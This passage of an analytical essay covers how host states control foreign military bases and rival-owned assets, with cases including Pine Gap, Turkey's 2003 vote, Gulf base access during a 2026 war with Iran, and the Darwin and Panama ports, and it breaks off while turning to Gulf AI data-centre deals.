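That same power let Okinawa bargain for compensation, as Nakaima's decision in 2013 shows. Compensation is most likely where local leaders can delay a project but not stop it. Where they can do neither, protest may gain nothing. In Vicenza, tens of thousands of people marched against the expansion of an American base in 2007, but the Italian government let it go ahead.

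Even closure can be temporary, as the later return of American forces to both the Philippines and Ecuador shows.

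## Who decides how a facility is used in a war?

A host that can't or won't close a base may still be able to stop the guest from using it for a particular operation. Whether it can depends partly on what the two governments agreed about consent, and partly on whether the host can tell what the guest is doing.

### How hosts control use

Some agreements only oblige the guest to consult. In 1960 the United States promised Japan "prior consultation" on using bases there for combat other than in Japan's defence, and on major changes to its forces and equipment there. Japan's government says no such consultation has ever taken place, although American forces based in Japan took part in the wars in Vietnam and Iraq. The two governments read the clause narrowly, so a ship that leaves Japan and gets its combat orders at sea does not count as operating from Japan. Japan also agreed, in a secret minute,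 that American forces could use the bases at once if fighting resumed in Korea.

Britain has a stronger formula on paper. Under a communiqué of January 1952, the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency is a matter for "joint decision" by the two governments. Margaret Thatcher consented in April 1986, when American bombers flew from England to attack Libya. France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their airspace, so they took a longer route.

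Spain's 1988 agreement with the United States lists the purposes for which the Americans may use Spanish bases. Any other use needs prior authorisation from the Spanish government, which decides case by case. If it doesn't reply, the request counts as refused.

A joint command gives the host a share in decisions, but only about the forces under that command. In South Korea, an American general with a Korean deputy leads the Combined Forces Command and answers to both governments. The United States can still send its troops stationed there to a war elsewhere. In 2006 South Korea said it respected the American need to do this, and the United States said it respected South Korea's position that it would not be drawn into a regional conflict against its people's will. Neither government said what would happen if these positions clashed.

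An intelligence station is harder for a host to control this way because it has no separate missions to approve. Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia, controls American spy satellites and processes the signals they collect. Australians had reason to worry about such sites after October 1973, when the United States put its forces worldwide on alert, including a naval communications station in Western Australia, without telling the Australian government.

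Australia's policy is now that such facilities operate with its "full knowledge and concurrence". Stephen Smith, then defence minister, explained both terms in 2013. Full knowledge means that Australia understands in detail every capability and activity on its territory. Concurrence means that it approves the presence of a capability or function, but not necessarily each task. Australia could therefore know that Pine Gap can locate a mobile phone, and approve that function, without approving an American strike on the person carrying it.

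Australians work throughout the station and hold the post of deputy chief, which makes the claim of full knowledge fairly credible. The claim of concurrence is weaker because Australia gives it in advance and in general terms, and so seems to have no routine way to stop the station from being used in a particular war.

### Turkey's vote in 2003

On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament narrowly refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey. Members voted 264 to 250 in favour of the government's motion, with 19 abstentions, but the motion needed a majority of the 533 members present and fell three votes short.

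In March 2003, Turkey's parliament rejected a motion that would have admitted about 62,000 American troops for the invasion of Iraq. Ships carrying the equipment of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division were waiting off the Turkish coast and had to sail to Kuwait instead, so the division missed the start of the invasion. The refusal was only partial, because Turkey opened its airspace to American aircraft later that month.

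Turkey's constitution requires parliament to approve the arrival of foreign troops, which allowed parliament to block a deployment the government wanted. In 2026 governments mostly made these decisions themselves, and several changed their minds within weeks.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later, Spain's foreign minister, José Manuel Albares, ruled out using the bases at Rota and Morón for attacks on Iran. Fifteen American aircraft had left the two bases by then, and at least seven landed at Ramstein in Germany, according to flight-tracking data in ARY News' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026). OPB's *A rift between Spain and Trump widens over Spanish opposition* (2026) explains that most were refuelling aircraft, which the US military moved because they could not launch their missions from Spain.

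The Aviationist (2026) reports that Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told parliament Spain had rejected every flight plan involving operations in Iran, including those of refuelling aircraft. By 30 March Spain had also closed its airspace to such flights, but it did not ask the Americans to leave Rota or Morón.

Britain also refused at first, but on 1 March Prime Minister Keir Starmer authorised the use of British bases for collective self-defence. That category turned out to be broad enough to include strikes inside Iran. Britain later let American bombers at RAF Fairford strike Iranian missile sites that were attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to *US removes B-1 bombers from UK base amid security concerns* (Herbst-Bayliss, 2026). Such strikes may well protect ships, but few people would expect "defensive" use to include bombing raids. Italy, like Spain, declined to give American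 planes access to its bases for the war.

The Gulf states had tried to stay out of the war. A month before it began, Saudi Arabia told Iran that it would not allow its territory or airspace to be used for attacks. The United Arab Emirates promised the same and ruled out logistical support, and Kuwait made a similar statement, as Kudrin (2026) recounts in *The U.S.-Iran War*. Iran attacked all three anyway, along with Qatar and Bahrain. Its targets included the air bases at Al Udeid in Qatar and Al Dhafra in the Emirates, the American naval base in Bahrain, and oil facilities, airports, hotels, a desalination plant and commercial data centres.

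Reports conflict on what these hosts allowed. In *American Bases in the Gulf*, an essay for the Middle East Institute, Gause (2026) writes that every Gulf government refused to let American forces launch attacks from its facilities but allowed other uses such as refuelling. This matches their public statements. But the Wall Street Journal reported on 23 March that Saudi Arabia had agreed to open King Fahd Air Base, in the west of the country. Ynetnews, relaying that report, describes the purpose as striking Iran. Middle East Eye confirmed the opening with its own American and Western sources, who spoke of expanded access and overflight. The Journal also found videos of missiles flying towards Iran from Bahrain, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Saudis and UAE take steps toward joining Iran war, WSJ reports* (2026).

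Most likely, Gause describes the hosts' declared policy, and at least Saudi Arabia and Bahrain departed from it in March. There is good evidence that the Saudis opened a new base, but much weaker evidence that American aircraft bombed Iran from it.

On 27 March an Iranian missile and drones hit Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, wounding several American service members and damaging several refuelling aircraft, according to PBS News' *U.S. troops wounded, planes damaged in Iranian strike on Saudi air base* (2026). A ceasefire began on 8 April.

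#### The refusals in May

On 4 May the United States began Project Freedom, an operation to guide merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump paused it a day later. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had suspended American access to their bases and airspace, according to Middle East Eye's *Gulf states derailed Trump's 'Project Freedom' by cutting US access*, which relies partly on American officials who spoke to NBC News.

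Two Saudi sources gave a narrower account in AFP's *Saudi banned US use of bases, airspace for Hormuz operation* (2026). They said the ban covered only this operation, which Saudi Arabia expected to fail and escalate the conflict, and that access for other purposes would continue. Both accounts could be true if the Saudis cut off access for a few days and then restored it. Saudi officials also had a reason to play down the quarrel once the operation was over.

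The evidence that the Emirates refused that month is weak. On 18 May Trump said he had called off a strike planned for the next day because Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had asked him to (Sobhan 2026, *Trump says he paused attack on Iran at Gulf leaders' request*). IBTimes UK's *Major Setback for US* describes this as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates blocking American strikes, but there is little other evidence that the Emirates did more than ask for a delay and repeat their old promise.

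#### Fairford in October

The ceasefire collapsed in July. In late September British police arrested five men over a suspected plot against RAF Fairford, where a dozen American B-1 bombers were stationed. On 30 September Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, said there were "strong indications" of Iranian involvement, which Iran denied. The Pentagon confirmed on 4 October that all the bombers had gone back to the United States.

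Nothing suggests that Britain withdrew its permission. The United States stopped using the base, apparently because it could not be sure of protecting the aircraft. *B-1B Bombers Make Hasty Departure From England* (Altman, 2026) reports that Iran had openly threatened the base earlier. If Iran was behind the plot, a few arrests in Gloucestershire had the same effect as the Spanish government's refusal of permission.

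### What can the guest do about a refusal?

On 3 March Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain and said the United States could use the base anyway. OPB's *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We could just fly in and use it."

Using a base against the host country's wishes can be difficult. In October 1985 American fighters forced an airliner carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship Achille Lauro to land at Sigonella, a base in Sicily that Italy shares with the US Navy. American special forces surrounded the plane, but Italian troops surrounded the Americans, who backed down. In 2026 the US military moved its aircraft rather than challenge Spain.

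The trade threat did not soften Spain's policy, which had grown stricter by the end of the month. Boycotting Spain alone would be awkward because EU members negotiate trade as a bloc, so the dispute would be with all of them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then said that if allies denied the United States basing rights when it needed them, NATO was "not a very good arrangement" and would have to be re-examined, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. For Rubio, then, much of the value of bases in Europe lies in using them for wars elsewhere, which is the use a European host has least reason to approve.

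Having an alternative base helps a guest state more than threatening the host does. Spain's refusal caused the Americans some inconvenience, but they could use Ramstein instead. They had fewer alternatives to Saudi Arabia. bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* cites an American official who told NBC that in some cases there was no other route. The US military needed Saudi Arabia and Jordan for bases, Kuwait for overflight, and Oman for overflight and naval logistics. This is probably why one telephone call from Riyadh could help halt an operation, while Spain's much more vocal refusal only led the US to move some aircraft.

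### Can a host stay neutral?

Under the law of neutrality, the territory of a country that stays out of a war is inviolable, so neither side may fight there. In return, the country has two duties, which Kudrin takes from the work of Jeremy Davis. It must not take part in the war, which rules out giving either side troops, supplies or logistical support, including bases for resupply. It must also prevent both sides from using its territory for the war.

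Most of these rules come from the Hague Conventions of 1907. The Gulf states never joined them, but many scholars consider the rules binding on all states as customary law.

A host might argue that it did nothing during the war, because it had agreed to the base years earlier. Kudrin replies that Article 3 of the Fifth Hague Convention also forbids a warring state to use installations that it set up on neutral soil before the war. But the article covers only wireless stations and other equipment for communicating with forces, so it fits a relay station much better than an airfield. Article 2 forbids moving troops, munitions or supplies across neutral territory, and Article 5 obliges the neutral country to stop such acts. Together, Articles 2 and 5 cover much of what a large air base does in wartime.

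By this standard, refusing to allow strikes is not enough to remain neutral. A host that lets American tankers refuel bombers on their way to Iran is providing logistical support, even if no bomber lands there. Spain's position, which excluded the tankers too, is much easier to reconcile with neutrality than the one Gause attributes to the Gulf states.

If a host fails in its duties, the other side may have a right of self-help. Under a modern manual on air and missile warfare, which Kudrin quotes, Iran could use the force necessary to end a serious violation if it had no feasible and timely alternative. The UN Charter is stricter: it permits force on another state's territory only in rare cases, such as self-defence against an armed attack, and the force must be necessary and proportionate. Where the two conflict, the Charter prevails, and according to the British military manual, the older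 law is largely superseded.

Whether Iran could lawfully strike Al Udeid is open to legal dispute, especially as any missile aimed at Americans there also hits Qatari territory. It clearly could not lawfully strike hotels and a desalination plant, because a host's breach of neutrality would justify, at most, force to stop that breach.

A neutral country may defend itself, and shooting down incoming missiles does not make it a party to the war. But its defense can also help one side fight, since a Qatari interceptor may save an American tanker that flies again the next day. Strikes on Iranian soil are even harder to call neutral. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates secretly carried out some, according to a New York Times report cited by IBTimes UK.

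Finally, a host can share responsibility for an unlawful attack without fighting. Under the general law of state responsibility, it is responsible only if it actually knew the circumstances and its help contributed meaningfully to the attack. This gives hosts an odd incentive to know less, because a host that insists on full knowledge of what happens on its territory, as Australia does, gains control but loses the defence that it didn't know.

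### Do bases draw fire?

Some citizens of the Gulf states believe that American bases dragged them into a war they had no say in starting. Gause disagrees. He thinks it very unlikely that Iran would have spared these states if they had cooperated with the United States but had no American bases. Iran wanted to hurt the world economy until the United States stopped, and the Gulf's oil and gas made it the obvious place to do so, which is why Iran struck pipelines and airports there.

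He also counts only one military attack by a state on any of the six Gulf monarchies from the Gulf War of 1990–91 until Israel bombed Qatar in September 2025, Iran's 2019 strike on Saudi oil facilities. He discounts Iran's June 2025 missile strike on the American air base in Qatar as telegraphed and largely symbolic. He thinks deterrence failed in 2026 because the United States stopped deterring Iran and tried to overthrow its government, which then had no reason to hold back.

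The June 2025 strike deserves more weight than he gives it, because Iran chose a base when it wanted to hit one target in the Gulf and then stop. Fairford is also a problem for his argument. The Gloucestershire village has no importance to the world energy economy, so if the plot was Iranian, the bombers were the reason. In April Iran also struck American forces that had moved to Bubiyan Island in Kuwait, so its targeting changed with the troops' location.

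Both views may be right about different kinds of war. Bases seem to draw the first attacks in a limited exchange, while a government fighting for survival attacks whatever will hurt its enemy most. Better evidence could test this explanation.

| Evidence | If bases draw fire | If Gulf states are targets anyway | The record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of targets | Mostly bases | Energy and civilian sites too | Both |
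| After a host permits more | Attacks on that host rise | Little change | Iran hit Prince Sultan days after reports of the Saudi decision, but its attacks were already growing |
| After a host refuses | Attacks fall | Little change | Unclear, because a ceasefire was in force in May |
| Hosts with formal bases (Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar) against those with only access arrangements (Oman, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates) | More attacks on the first group | Attacks follow energy and economic importance | Needs a count by country and target, adjusted for distance from Iran |

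Iranian records of how commanders chose their targets would be better than any of these. The comparison between hosts is the most practical test, though it can't fully separate the effect of the bases from that of the alliance. Gause regards the bases as a consequence of the Gulf states' ties with the United States, so the states with the most bases may also be the ones Iran had the most other reasons to attack.

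### Would Chinese threats turn Filipinos against American operations?

A rival may not need to attack a host country if a threat can persuade its public to refuse the use of a facility. The Philippines is an obvious target for such a threat. One of the sites it opened to American forces in 2023 is 266 miles from Taiwan, and President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. has said that offensive action from these sites would be "outside the parameters" of what the two countries discussed.

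Lyells (2024), in *The Determinates of Security Policy Approval*, tested such threats in a survey experiment with 1,825 people in the Philippines in June 2023. Everyone read about a crisis in which China moves what could be an invasion force into position opposite Taiwan and American forces gather in the Philippines. Lyells then randomly assigned each person one of four Chinese responses:

- China sends diplomats and makes no public threat;
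- China threatens to cut all economic ties if the Philippines lets American forces fight from its territory;
- China threatens to attack American forces in the Philippines and the ports, airfields and other facilities that supply them;
- China makes the same military threat but offers, if the Philippines refuses the Americans, to recognise its claims in the South China Sea and withdraw from the disputed areas.

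People then rated their support for American combat operations from Philippine territory on a seven-point scale. The economic threat had no detectable effect. The military threats had a small effect, reducing the share choosing "support" from about 21% to 18% and raising the share choosing "strongly oppose" from about 9% to 11%. The offer on the South China Sea added nothing, although Lyells had expected it to be the most effective response. The military threats worked better on people who already liked China or wanted the Philippines to stay out of other countries' affairs.

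These results probably understate what a real threat could do. Participants who read about no threat still knew that China was preparing for war and that American forces were on Philippine soil, so they could guess what might follow, a possibility Lyells also raises. Reading a paragraph in an online survey is also much less frightening than facing a missile. And the answers were spread fairly evenly to begin with, so there was no solid majority for China to break up or for the United States to rely on.

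In the second half of the experiment, Lyells again assigned people at random to be told that President Marcos had either given in to China's demands or rejected them, and asked whether they approved. Those told of the decision they didn't want mostly moved towards neutrality, with little increase in disapproval. Lyells concludes that the United States should focus on persuading Philippine leaders and worry less about the public. The Gulf states' behaviour in 2026 fits that advice, since their rulers opened and closed bases without asking anyone. But Marcos was very popular in June 2023 and his ratings fell sharply in 2025, so he may have less freedom now.

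*Public Opinions in the Philippines about a Taiwan Crisis* (Bernardo and Cao, 2026) reports a September 2025 survey of 1,200 Filipinos on whether they would approve if their president joined the United States in defending Taiwan, and why. Supporters most often cited the alliance, which many saw as an obligation or as a favour to return. Opponents mentioned the economy, regional stability and China's much greater strength. Asked about the Taiwan conflict in general, a majority expressed fear of war, and many preferred not to take sides. Joining a war is a bigger step than lending an airfield, so these answers don't directly measure consent to a facility's use. After the Iranian strikes on the Gulf, though, Filipinos have more reason to doubt that they could lend an airfield without being drawn into the war.

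## When do publics accept assets owned by a rival?

Nearly all surveys about foreign bases cover American ones, including Allen and colleagues' surveys in 14 countries. The evidence on a rival's military assets is mostly case studies, which differ in many ways at once. The best measurements are of how Germans react to a milder case, a Chinese company wanting to buy a German one.

### How Germans choose between investors

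*When Facts Fail* (Kaeppel, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 2,365 adults in a German household panel. On average, they guessed that 33% of foreign direct investment in Germany (foreign companies' stakes in German businesses) came from China. The true share was about 1%, and China ranked 13th among the investing countries. They were roughly right about the United States, guessing 25% when the share was 19%, but underestimated the share from other EU countries, guessing 29% when it was nearly 50%.

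People may give polite answers to a direct question about Chinese investors, so the researchers also ran a conjoint experiment. Each person saw two invented investment proposals and picked one, then did the same with new pairs. The researchers varied four features of every proposal at random:

- whether the investor came from China, the United States or another EU country;
- whether the investor was private or state-owned;
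- whether the German company was high-tech or low-tech;
- whether the investor was buying more or less than half of it.

Because the features varied independently, the Chinese and EU proposals differed on average only in the investor's origin. If people picked the EU proposals more often, it was because of that difference.

Chinese proposals were about 40 percentage points less likely to be chosen than otherwise identical EU ones, and American proposals about 20 points less likely. If the three origins came up equally often, these gaps imply that people picked about 70% of the EU proposals, 50% of the American ones and 30% of the Chinese ones. The 40-point gap is the difference between two of these rates, not the share of Germans who reject Chinese investors.

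The other features mattered much less. Among people who had received no extra information, a majority stake lowered a proposal's score by 13 points and a low-tech target lowered it by 7. Adding up the estimates shows that Germans preferred even the least attractive EU deal to the most attractive Chinese one. A state-owned EU firm buying a majority stake in a low-tech company scored 21 points below the ideal EU proposal, while a private Chinese firm buying a minority stake in a high-tech company scored 38 points below it.

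Another task measured the penalty in jobs. Respondents considered a German company with 500 employees that was going bankrupt and an EU buyer that promised to save 250 jobs. They then stated how many jobs a Chinese buyer would have to save for its offer to be equally attractive. The average answer was 363, or 344 when the competing buyer was American, so a Chinese company had to save roughly 40% more jobs. The wording presupposes that some number of jobs would be enough, so it is poor at detecting people who would refuse a Chinese owner on any terms. Still, the average German seems willing to accept a Chinese owner that saves enough additional jobs.

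Correcting the mistake about China's share did not reduce the penalty. Before these tasks, the researchers randomly assigned households to see the true shares beside their own guesses, to read experts' warnings about Chinese investment, to read experts' arguments in its favour, or to read nothing. Seeing the true shares improved people's opinion of what Chinese investment does for jobs and innovation by about 0.2 standard deviations, or half a point on an eleven-point scale. But neither the true shares nor the favourable arguments made people more willing to pick a Chinese investor.

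A likely reason is that jobs were not the main objection. Only about a quarter of the people given nothing to read thought Chinese investment was bad for jobs, whereas 64% of the whole sample thought it was bad for Germany's political autonomy. Someone who learns that the Chinese share is 1% still doesn't know what the Chinese government could do with it. Nobody in the experiment read about safeguards, such as regular inspections or a right to cancel the deal, so we don't know whether these would work better than facts about size. Correcting similar errors did improve attitudes in an earlier Canadian experiment (Li et al., 2019), so the German result may not hold everywhere.

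East Germans were less hostile to Chinese investment than West Germans, although nearly all the large Chinese investments are in the south and west. Research on American bases would suggest the opposite, because it links contact and local benefits to warmer opinions. The East's communist past probably explains part of the difference. Controlling for the amount of Chinese investment in each state shrinks the East-West gap by only 10 to 30%.

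The distrust is not mutual. In a separate online survey of 2,000 people in China in August 2024, more than 80% said German investment was good for their country. Some may have been reluctant to criticise their government's policy, as Kaeppel and colleagues point out, but Germany also poses little threat to China.

### Does it matter what the rival allows at home?

Chinese law restricts foreign takeovers more heavily than American law, and American politicians often complain that this is unfair. Chilton, Milner and Tingley (2017), in *Reciprocity and Public Opposition to Foreign Direct Investment*, tested whether the public cares about such differences. In February 2015 they surveyed 2,010 adults in the United States and 1,659 in China. Each person read descriptions of five invented takeovers of companies in their own country, with details varied at random as in the German study, and said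 whether the government should block each one.

| Feature of the takeover | Change in opposition, US | Change in opposition, China |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's country has some restrictions on similar purchases | +11 points | +8 points |
| Buyer's country bans them | +16 | +19 |
| Buyer's country has signed a treaty allowing them | −1 | −5 |
| Government owns the buyer | +1 | Little change |
| Industry poses a high risk to national security | +17 | Not asked |
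| Buyer's country is a security threat | +11 | Not asked |
| Buyer is Chinese | +6 | Not asked |

The first three rows compare the buyer's country with one that has no restrictions, and the last two compare it with an unspecified "foreign country". The Chinese column has gaps because the researchers could not get legal approval to ask people in China about national security or rival countries.

A ban in the buyer's country raised Americans' opposition about as much as a sensitive industry did, while a treaty guaranteeing access barely reduced it. A follow-up examined this difference with 838 Americans, who read that another country had become more or less open to American buyers. In all four comparisons, people punished a closed country more than they rewarded an open one, though only two of the differences were significant at the 5% level. A rival that refuses to host foreign assets can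 probably expect less consent abroad, but it shouldn't expect to gain much support by opening up.

The penalty for being Chinese was only 6 points in this study, compared with 40 in Germany. Part of the gap may reflect worsening opinions of China in many Western countries between 2015 and 2023, but the two numbers also measure different things. The Americans judged one deal at a time and compared China with an unnamed country, while the Germans had to choose between China and, often, their closest partners. A host with several offers may therefore treat a rival much more harshly than a host with only one.

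Both studies are about buying companies. Chilton and colleagues chose takeovers partly because they expected more opposition to takeovers than to new investments, so a rival that builds a new site might face less opposition than one that buys a company. But neither study asked about anything as sensitive as a naval base.

### Six facilities in practice

In none of the six cases below did the host's voters decide directly whether to let the owner in.

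| Facility | Owner or tenant | How it got in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porkkala, Finland | Soviet military | Armistice, 1944 | Returned in 1956 |
| Sevastopol, Ukraine | Russia's Black Sea Fleet | Treaty in 1997, extended in 2010 | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 |
| Naval base, Djibouti | Chinese navy | Agreement with the government; opened in 2017 | Still open |
| Darwin port, Australia | Landbridge, a private Chinese company | 99-year lease from a regional government, 2015 | Lease in force but in dispute |
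| Balboa and Cristóbal ports, Panama | CK Hutchison, a Hong Kong company | Concession from 1997, renewed in 2021 | Panama took them over in 2026 |
| Akkuyu nuclear plant, Turkey | Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation | Agreement between governments, 2010 | First reactor nearly ready |

People know about most of these cases because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often such arrangements fail.

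#### Bases the host could not remove

Finland agreed to the Soviet base at Porkkala because it had lost a war. The Soviet Union demanded a fifty-year lease of the peninsula, which put Soviet guns within range of Helsinki. Roughly 7,000 residents had about ten days to leave. Finnish trains later crossed the area with their windows shuttered so passengers could not see the base. Finns mostly kept quiet about the base in public, but their silence is weak evidence that they accepted it, since a serious attempt to remove the Soviet forces could have restarted the war.

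The Soviet Union returned its Porkkala base to Finland 38 years early, and Finnish opinion was probably not the main reason. Soviet leaders wanted to show that they were easing tensions with the West, and longer-range weapons had made the base less useful. Finland had also just extended its friendship treaty with Moscow. The decision to leave was up to the Soviet Union, as it is up to the United States at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba.

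Ukraine inherited its Russian base when the Soviet Union broke up. Agreements signed in 1997 allowed Russia to keep its fleet at Sevastopol until 2017 and station up to 25,000 troops in Crimea. The rent was about $98 million a year, most of which went towards Ukraine's debts. In 2010 President Viktor Yanukovych extended the lease to 2042 in return for cheaper gas. Parliament approved the extension with 236 of its 450 votes while opposition members threw eggs and smoke bombs. Many people in Sevastopol were glad to have the fleet, which was a large local employer.

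Protesters drove Yanukovych from power in February 2014. Russian troops, some of them from the fleet's own bases, then took control of Crimea. Russia annexed it in March and cancelled the lease, since it no longer recognised Crimea as Ukrainian. The lease had required the Russians to leave by a set date, but the forces Ukraine was hosting helped make that date meaningless. The fleet's popularity in Sevastopol did not help Ukraine either. Local goodwill, which research on American bases treats as a sign that hosting is working, can weaken the host when the guest has a claim on the territory.

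Djibouti could not expel the Chinese navy by force any more than Ukraine could expel the Russians. It is safer mostly because American, French, Japanese and Italian forces are also based there, so a Chinese attempt to take territory would immediately involve several other powers. The government has also shown it will remove a commercial owner. In 2018 it seized a container terminal run by DP World, a Dubai company, and has been fighting the resulting claims since.

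Djibouti also gets visible benefits from China, whose loans paid for much of its railway to Addis Ababa and for a pipeline that brings in drinking water from Ethiopia. The best-known complaint about the Chinese base came from the United States, which also has a base in Djibouti. In 2018 it said lasers pointed from the Chinese base had injured two American airmen, which China denied. Djibouti's government tolerates little opposition or independent journalism, so the lack of public protest is weak evidence that people approve of the base.

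#### Darwin

The port of Darwin is the best-documented case, because Australia is a democracy with frequent polls and the port's lease has been in dispute for over a decade. The Northern Territory's government leased the port to Landbridge, a private Chinese company, in October 2015 (Laurenceson, Bretherton and colleagues, 2016, *Chinese investment in critical infrastructure*). The federal board that reviews foreign investment did not review the deal, because it looked at such sales only if a foreign government owned the buyer. Scott Morrison, then the treasurer, closed this loophole too late to affect the Darwin lease, a delay that Strategic Analysis Australia complains about in *Darwin Port*.

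Critics feared that a Chinese operator of Darwin's port could watch how Australian warships and visiting American marines load, move and communicate. Dennis Richardson, the head of Australia's defence department, called the idea that China had a strategic plan for Darwin "alarmist nonsense". He pointed out that a port operator cannot invite foreign warships, because each visit needs the federal government's clearance. That rule is a better safeguard against a Chinese naval base than against spying, though his department had looked for a security risk and found none.

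The United States, which rotates marines through Darwin, was unhappy that Australia had not consulted it about the port lease. President Obama complained about this, according to The Strategist's *The Darwin Port lease*, which considered the complaint an affront to Australian sovereignty. A poll commissioned by the US State Department found that 43% of Australians saw "a lot of risk" to national security in the deal, 46% saw some risk and 11% saw none.

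Laurenceson and colleagues objected that the poll had nothing to compare these figures with. Only 37% of Australians had favoured any foreign investment in ports and airports in 2014, so many would have seen some risk whoever the buyer was. In their own ports survey, the size of the foreign stake mattered most. China was the least popular of five possible sources of investment, but its score was not clearly different from India's, and a smaller foreign stake or other good terms could offset its unpopularity. These findings call for some caution because the institute that published the paper was set up with money from a Chinese property developer. But the same institute's later polling has been much less favourable to Landbridge. Collinson and Burke (2025) surveyed 2,045 Australian adults, and 75% supported the government's decision to end the lease, as Pearls and Irritations' *Australians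 are markedly more worried about the US* reports.

No change in the official view of the risk explains this. In 2023 a government review found it unnecessary to vary or cancel the lease, according to The Daily Declaration (2023), and the government accepted that advice. During the 2025 election campaign, however, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to return the port to Australian hands. Some voters may have followed the main parties, which by then agreed with each other. China had also restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and coal in 2020, which gave Australians a reason to distrust Chinese owners regardless of how Landbridge ran the port.

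Warmer feelings towards China have not made Chinese investment more popular. In 2026, 61% of Australians saw China as more of an economic partner than a security threat, up 11 points in a year (Lowy Institute, 2026). Yet the share who wanted Australia to do more to attract Chinese investment stayed at 22% (Lowy Institute, *2026 Report*, 2026). Similarly, in the German experiment, people's general assessment improved, but their willingness to accept a Chinese owner did not.

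Australia has found it hard to act on this opinion. In April 2026 Landbridge began arbitration under Australia's free trade agreement with China. In November Albanese said that negotiations over the port were under way, but Landbridge denied this and said it was not a willing seller, according to The Maritime Executive's *Darwin Port Arbitration Proceeds as Landbridge Denies Lease Negotiations*. A visiting group from the US Congress kept up American pressure by urging ministers to end the lease sooner, according to *US pressure over Chinese firm's Darwin Port lease* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in presenting Australia as obedient.

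#### Panama

Panama moved faster, under heavier pressure. It owns and manages the Panama Canal, but a subsidiary of CK Hutchison, which a Hong Kong family controls, had run two of the canal's ports, one at each end, since 1997. The arrangement had drawn little international attention. After returning to office in 2025, President Trump alleged that China was "running" the canal.

In 2025 the company tried to leave by selling its ports around the world. It announced a $23 billion deal with a group that included the American investment firm BlackRock, but the deal stalled. Panama's supreme court struck down the contract for the two canal ports in January 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *CK Hutchison seeks over $1.5 billion from Panama over port*, and the government took over the ports in February. The court ruled on constitutional grounds, and the timing does not prove that it gave in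 to Trump. But the contract had lasted for almost three decades, and Panama had renewed it only five years earlier.

The subsidiary is now seeking at least $2 billion from Panama for breaking the contract. In August CK Hutchison brought a separate claim for more than $1.5 billion under an investment treaty, according to ABC News' *Hong Kong conglomerate seeks $1.5 billion in damages from Panama* (2026). The two claims may overlap, so Panama might not owe the sum of both if it lost. Still, the host bears the cost of removing an owner that its ally objected to, which helps explain why Australia would rather negotiate.

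In both countries, most of the controversy began after Americans complained, so it is hard to tell how much the public objected to the Chinese owner and how much it reacted to the quarrel with an ally. The governments' responses also suggest that dependence on the ally matters more than the strength of public feeling. Polls show clear support in Australia for ending the lease, but the government has not ended it. Panama, a much weaker country facing an American president who had threatened to take back the canal, acted within about a year.

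#### Akkuyu

The Russian nuclear plant at Akkuyu, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, will be much harder to replace than a port operator. Its four 1,200-megawatt reactors should eventually meet about a tenth of Turkey's electricity needs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Akkuyu NPP’s Unit 1 launch set for fall 2026* (2026). Rosatom is paying for most of the construction and will own and run the plant. In return, Turkey promised to buy a large part of the electricity at a fixed price for 15 years.

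Akkuyu's first reactor was meant to start in 2023. World Nuclear News' *Cold hydraulic tests under way at Turkey's Akkuyu 1* (2026) reports that Rosatom finished building it in June 2026, began testing, and planned to load the fuel and start it up in the autumn. In September Turkey's energy minister promised that it would operate by the end of the year, according to Sputnik's *First Unit of Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant To Start Operating* (2026). By late November Russia's deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, expected commissioning only to begin in December, according to Sputnik's *Akkuyu Nuclear Power Plant Commissioning to Begin in December* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its dates are more likely to be too early than too late.

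Turks have noticed the plant, and some have protested near the site. Polls after the Fukushima disaster in 2011 found a majority against nuclear power. Much of this opposition has been about accidents and the environment, and it might have been as strong if a French or Japanese company had been building the reactors.

Turkey can inspect Akkuyu far more easily than Finland could inspect Porkkala. Turkey's own regulator licenses the reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The United States has objected less to Akkuyu than to Turkey's purchase of Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme over the missiles, arguing that their radar could help Russia learn how to detect the aircraft. The fears about Darwin were similar. Allies seem to object more when a rival's asset might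 reveal their military secrets than when it only makes the host dependent on the rival.

Dependence on Russia may turn out to be the bigger problem for Turkey. Until the first reactor starts, Turkey could fall out with Rosatom without losing any of its current electricity supply. After that, it would need Russian fuel and engineers to keep the plant running, unless it went through a slow and expensive change of supplier.

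## Who controls AI data centres built abroad?

In May 2025, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, his administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of American AI chips for data centres on their own soil. It is less obvious who is in charge of these projects than of a foreign military base, where the visiting country usually brings its own equipment and runs most operations. Companies backed by the Gulf governments lead the construction, while Americans supply the chips, much of the expertise and many of the expected customers.

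### The terms of the Gulf deals

The Emirati campus, in Abu Dhabi, would eventually have a capacity of 5 gigawatts and cover 10 square miles. Its developer is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and its president's brother. The first part is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster. According to the partners' announcement, G42 will build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia is also among the partners. In Saudi Arabia the main developer is Humain, which belongs to the state's Public Investment Fund.

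Much of what people repeat about these deals comes from press reports. In the table below, "published" marks terms from an official announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Most of the reported terms come from Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, an analysis from soon after the deals. The Emirati promises come from a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

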